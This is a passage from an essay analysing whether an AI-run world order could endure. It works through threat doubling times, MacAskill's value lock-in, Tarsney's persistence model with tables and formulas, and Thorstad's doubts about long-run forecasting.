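A hypothetical threat shows when this works. It spreads from person to person, and the institution notices it once it has affected 1,000 people. Ten doublings later, at about a million people, it becomes unstoppable. The response takes six months, so it is in time only if the number of people affected takes more than about 18 days to double.

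| Time the threat takes to double | Warning time | Warning time if noticed at 100 people | Does a six-month response work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 13 years | Yes |
| 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 27 weeks | Only if noticed at 100 people |
| 3 days | 30 days | 40 days | No |

Making detection ten times more sensitive adds over three years of warning for the slow threat, where the order already had plenty of time, but only ten days for the fast one. To stop the fast threat, the order would have to cut its response time from six months to about a month. An AI could make the decision in seconds, but producing a vaccine and giving it to people would still take time. The order's enemies might also have AI, which could speed up the threat as much as the response. If the order reacts automatically to save time, it may act before it can find out that an alarm is false.

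Only preparations made in advance help against the fastest threats. The order could keep stores of food, spare power stations and copies of its AI in distant places. These reserves help against many dangers, including some nobody has thought of. Thorstad reports that specialists in very long-term risks increasingly take this approach, listing possible dangers and managing them without estimating how likely each one is.

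Copies protect against accidents that strike one place at a time, but they are less useful against a fault they all share. If the original AI misunderstood the constitution, every copy does too, and checking new versions against the original will preserve the mistake. An enemy who finds a way to deceive one copy can probably deceive the rest. As with the hundred linked democracies in an earlier section, adding more copies doesn't remove the risks they share.

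Some dangers also need action long before they do harm. An institution may have to start decades ahead to pay for an ageing population or move a city away from a rising sea, but people can forecast both that far ahead. Re-planning works least well when preparation takes decades and the warning comes only days before the danger. For example, a country without the industry to make a certain defence can't build that industry after an attack has begun.

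### Making the world easier to predict

An institution could also improve its forecasts by preventing change. If nobody may form a rival party, next year's government is easy to forecast. In the earlier example of a country that switches between democracy and dictatorship, the same forecaster could predict much further ahead when switches were rarer.

MacAskill describes several ways AI could do this. A world government would have no foreign competitors, and its leaders might live indefinitely. The order could design new minds, and perhaps children, to approve of it, so it would hardly need to watch them. If defence became much easier than attack, even separate states might keep their territory permanently. In his Forethought essay, he argues against the view that history will always be turbulent by comparing it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably during the spin but always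 settles in one slot.

With his list, MacAskill tries to show that AI would slow social change to a stop, as friction does a roulette ball. He is persuasive about some sources of change, such as the deaths of rulers, but others, such as earthquakes and new viruses, would continue because a government can't forbid them. Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, adds that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That is far beyond any practical plan, but it is a reason to doubt claims about "forever".

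Preventing change can also make other dangers worse. A ban on research would delay new medicines as well as new weapons, so the institution would have only old medicines to treat the next epidemic. Citizens designed to approve of everything wouldn't complain when a policy was failing, so the institution would lose one of its best sources of early warning. It also might not know whether it had reached technological maturity, because a century without discoveries could mean either that there was nothing left to find or that people had stopped looking.

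The forecasts of an institution run by AI would improve most on the subjects it controls. If it predicted 99% of events correctly, those may be mainly events it arranged, and its record would be weak evidence that it could predict the next surprise from outside.

### How quickly the effects of a choice disappear

Even if the order survives, its founders may want to know whether their choices will still make a difference. Tarsney's model helps answer that question. He built it to test longtermism, the view that we should choose our actions mainly by their effects on the far future. The obvious objection to longtermism is that nobody can predict those effects.

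In the model, somebody acts today to make it slightly more likely that the world will be in a good state a thousand years from now. After that, events occur at an average rate of r a year that wipe out the difference the action made. If the good state is having a certain constitution, a revolution could wipe out the difference by abolishing it. So could a reform movement that would have introduced the same constitution anyway. The chance that the difference is still there t years later is

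e^(−rt)

Adding this up over all future years gives an average duration of about 1/r. At a rate of 1% a year, the difference lasts 100 years on average, and at 0.01% it lasts 10,000 years.

Tarsney uses the model to compare spending $1 million on public health now with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. He assumes the second option would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. The table shows the expected good from reducing extinction risk divided by the good from public health, so a figure above 1 means that reducing extinction risk is expected to do more good.

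| Yearly rate of disruption | If people stay on Earth | If they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.1% | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.01% | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.001% | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.012 | 47 million |

If people settle other stars, reducing extinction risk is the better choice when the rate of disruptions is below 0.000135 a year, or about one in 7,400 years. If they stay on Earth, the rate has to be below 0.000000012 a year, or about one in 83 million years. These thresholds rest on deliberately cautious assumptions. When Tarsney assumes the money is 5,000 times more effective at preventing extinction and that life on Earth will one day be worth 100 times as much as now, the threshold for staying on Earth rises to 0.006 a year, or about one in 170 years.

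Tarsney suspects that the rate, r, is higher for institutions and values than for human extinction, because it is easier to undo a reform, or to achieve it later, than to bring back a species. MacAskill in effect argues that AI could make the rate for institutions extremely low. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI-run order could last is therefore about the size of r, which nobody has measured for an order of this kind.

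Historical evidence favours a high rate. Thorstad describes studies of the heavy American bombing of Japan and Vietnam. Half a century later, the worst-hit areas were no poorer or less populated than the least-hit areas, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have found a few effects that may have lasted for centuries, such as the plough's effect on gender roles, but others dispute many of these findings. MacAskill could fairly answer that none of this happened in a world where AI enforced the rules, but then history can't confirm how low the rate would be in such a world.

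Thorstad has a second doubt, about whether a lasting effect would be a good one. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, and even now it is hard to say whether for better or worse. When forecasts are this poor, he thinks, the possible good and bad effects largely cancel out. He borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson for how much of a forecast benefit a planner should believe:

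D = 1 / (1 + variance of the forecast's errors / variance of the true effects)

The formula assumes that the planner thought good and bad effects equally likely before seeing the forecast. If the forecast's errors are typically three times as large as the true effects, the ratio of variances is 9 and D is 0.1. An AI that predicted a founding law would produce a benefit of 100 five centuries later should then plan as if the benefit were 10. Better forecasting would help by making the errors smaller.

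Tarsney thinks that much better knowledge would enormously increase people's influence on the far future. He imagines a person with ordinary abilities who knows the true chances of every result of every possible action. She could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it. This is a good argument that ignorance limits people's influence more than weakness does. But she knows far more than anyone could work out from the evidence available at the time. A real AI would face uncertainty it could not remove, so it might never be able to write such a book.

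### When nobody knows the rate

The results also change if the rate of disruption is uncertain. Suppose a new order is equally likely to be fragile, with a 1% yearly risk of collapse, or sturdy, with a 0.01% risk. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 45%, nearly all of it from the possibility that it is sturdy. Using the average of the two rates, about 0.5%, would wrongly put that chance below 1%. If the order survives 500 years, it is over 99% likely to be sturdy.

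Tarsney uses uncertainty in a similar way. He thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a one-in-a-thousand chance either to a disruption rate of 0.0001% a year or lower or to humanity settling the stars. In his model, these two small chances together make reducing extinction risk at least 47 times as good as public health. But nearly all of that advantage comes from a one-in-a-million possibility, and he worries about basing decisions on such remote chances. They are even less useful to an institution that needs to know what will probably happen.

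The rate may also change over time, but Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* considers a humanity that faces the same risk of extinction every century. Humanity would survive four more centuries on average if that risk were 20%, and nearly a thousand if it were 0.1%. Slightly reducing a high risk adds little time. Cutting the 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, in every future century would add just over half a century to the average.

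Average survival is much longer if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for three centuries and 0.1% per century after that, the same arithmetic gives about 513 centuries instead of four. Many people who worry about extinction believe the risk will fall in something like this way, and MacAskill's technological maturity would have a similar effect on an institution. Thorstad argues that this belief lacks good support. He also doubts that institutions founded today to reduce such risks will still exist, or have successors, in millions of years.

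An institution could try to estimate its own risk of collapse from its records. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 years without a collapse, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout. A hundred similar but independent institutions could collect the same evidence in 30 years, but a single world government would have no others to learn from.
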